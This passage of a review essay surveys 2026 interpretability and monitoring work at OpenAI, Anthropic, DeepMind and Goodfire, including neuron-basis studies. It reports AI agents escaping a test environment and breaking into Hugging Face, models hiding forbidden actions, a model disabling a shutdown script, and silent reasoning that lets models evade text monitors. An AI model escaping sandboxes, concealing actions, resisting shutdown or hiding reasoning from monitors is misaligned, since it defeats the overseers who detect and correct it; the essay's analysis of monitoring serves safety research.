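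Gao's case is strongest when two explanations fit the same behavior, and ARC's vault example was meant to show that the hardest safety problems arise there too. But he measures progress by the quality of explanations, and he doesn't name a safety task that the sparse models have helped with. He also noted that the essay gave his personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

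### Probes and outside researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI's direction has to be inferred from several decisions. In 2025, its researchers used SAEs to explain emergent misalignment and also worked on sparse models. The company has since chosen a simpler method for monitoring its most advanced models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers: probes on the model's activations check for suspicious patterns, other models then read its reasoning and actions, and AI agents can investigate the full transcript before alerting a person.

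OpenAI tested this system on records of an incident in which its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That would have been early enough to stop them. The published result covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

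OpenAI's main evidence about alignment still comes from model behavior. Its *How we measure alignment* lists three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models during training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Probes presumably contribute to the second, because OpenAI tracks warning flags during training.

OpenAI has turned partly to outsiders for deeper analysis of its models' internals. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with four independent assessors. One was Goodfire, whose researchers will work inside OpenAI, mainly on monitoring and debugging training runs, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An OpenAI executive had earlier proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* from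 the Chinese technology site IT之家. During the talks, OpenAI was investigating safety incidents and wanted to understand its models' behavior better. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers.

OpenAI has therefore continued ambitious research on small models while relying on probes and behavioral tests for its most advanced ones. The offer for Goodfire shows how much at least one executive thought interpretability might be worth, but it isn't evidence that the technology works. The collaboration is also too new to have produced results.

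### Anthropic's shift toward near-term safety work

Anthropic had been the lab most committed to fully explaining how neural networks work. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent advances had made it conceivable to understand the inner workings of AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026), published on December 3, 2026, the company's interpretability team wrote that it had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how these interact, but over the past year had turned mostly to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

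Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with lost comparisons:

- Models have done harmful things in the real world, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly.
- Reading what models write may become a less reliable way of catching problems.
- Developers need to predict how training will affect a model's behavior in new situations. Alignment training often changes behavior only in narrow contexts.

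The team had also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, while work on tools that translate activations into text was progressing better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

The announcement describes a change already visible in Anthropic's safety assessments, which had come to use probes and natural language autoencoders for much of what they earlier did with SAE latents. But the company still does some work on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, includes preliminary work on a new type of SAE that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. The team also still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

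DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability research ended up similar, but the two labs work differently. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind want a measurable task to guide a project from early on. They report that Lindsey, at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but less helpful during the research. His team prefers to start with an interesting behavior and try many tools until they understand what is happening. Nanda and colleagues think the team is unusually successful at this, but they doubt that most researchers could do the same.

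### Why silent reasoning could weaken black-box baselines

Lindsey's point about reading what models write matters most for comparing automated discovery with simpler methods. When a model has to work through a hard problem in writing, someone monitoring the text can see many of the steps. If the model learns to do more of those steps in its activations, a monitor that reads only the text will miss more of them.

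Anthropic's Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also changed the design of its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published in Understanding AI, describes safety researchers' concerns that this change could make the models' thinking less transparent.

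A white-box monitor could become more valuable without improving if later models write less. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times. A text monitor catches 80 cases and a white-box monitor catches 50, but only five of those 50 are cases the text monitor missed. If a later model writes less and the text monitor catches only 40 cases, the white-box monitor could still catch 50, including 25 that the text monitor missed. Comparing the two monitors only on the earlier model would greatly underestimate the white-box monitor's later value.

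DeepMind's rule is to try simple methods first, and in the Gemini shutdown study that meant reading the model's written reasoning. If a future model gave no reasons for disabling the script, the same rule would lead to different choices. Researchers could still try different instructions, but they would have less idea which ones to try.

However, the argument applies to white-box methods in general, including the linear probe that beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, since probes also read activations. Silent reasoning gives an SAE no advantage over a probe for a concept that people can name and label. The argument supports automated discovery in particular only where a problem never appears in the text and nobody thinks to look for it. Even there, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles are alternatives to SAEs and circuit searches.

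Some black-box methods also don't depend on written reasoning. A monitor can judge a model from its actions alone, as in Anthropic's study of the break-ins, or an auditor can get the model to write unusual kinds of text, as in AuditBench. These methods may work on models that reason silently, but a model that had learned to conceal its behavior could still defeat them.

White-box tools might also become less effective on future models, because longer chains of silent reasoning could be harder to decode than the simple concepts that today's tools recognize. Black-box methods are still the right baseline for current models, but researchers need to compare them with white-box tools again on each new generation.

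### The return to individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Several studies in 2026 challenged this belief, and their results could make full decomposition more realistic. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents are (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Searching for circuits among neurons avoids training an SAE and losing information in its reconstruction.

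In October, Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had helped propose the superposition hypothesis, went further. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread their own early evidence. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also describes how neurons add related meanings as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

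His best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in such a model can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and Cammarata counts each side, or pole, separately:

| Share of neuron poles | What the audits found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

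The 90% is a share of poles (the two sides of a neuron), not of whole neurons. If the two sides were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and the two jobs could differ. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on how far the auditor looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The same footnote gives a figure closer to 97% for strong activations in smaller samples, and he asks readers to treat any such score as a rough guide.

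An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the two figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the earlier project used an older model, weaker tools and a different standard. He considers the newer work important but the excitement excessive. He quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI employees outside interpretability were celebrating a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought the work was merely fine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

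Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those parts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy. This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text.

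A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. Gao had proposed a similar test for explanations, but he wanted the replacement to leave the model no worse. A 27% shortfall for one neuron could become serious if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

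*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A full account of how the model predicts one word would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron were easy to read. Cammarata expects larger models to have an offsetting advantage, because their neurons are more specific and each explained neuron makes its neighbors easier to explain.

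In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from its fellows program that looked at what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John", so the neuron looks much more confusing than it is.

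In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time at most about 1% of the time. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

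Cammarata's figures and those of Tigges and colleagues measure how readable neurons are, but they don't yet show a safety benefit. The second part of the Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested safety uses. In it, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from their descriptions, the texts that activate them and their effects on the output, without anyone having to train an SAE or label examples.

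| Safety task | Result for neurons |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples |
| Steering a model's behavior | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviors |
| Checking whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge | Helped show how most of the tested methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it |

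On the first task, keyword search is the fair baseline for a developer without labels, and neurons generally beat it. At steering, neurons match trained methods, which is a modest gain because developers don't have to prepare contrasting prompts but get no better control.

The last two tasks are closer to automated discovery. For the audits, Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, so an auditor didn't have to guess the behavior first. Their test models had backdoors, emergent misalignment and other planted behaviors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. The work on dangerous knowledge examined cybersecurity facts that developers had tried to remove from public models. Analyzing neurons helped explain how the facts were hidden, which could help developers remove them more effectively. A developer who only wants to know whether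 the facts are still there can more simply retrain the model briefly on related material and see whether they come back.
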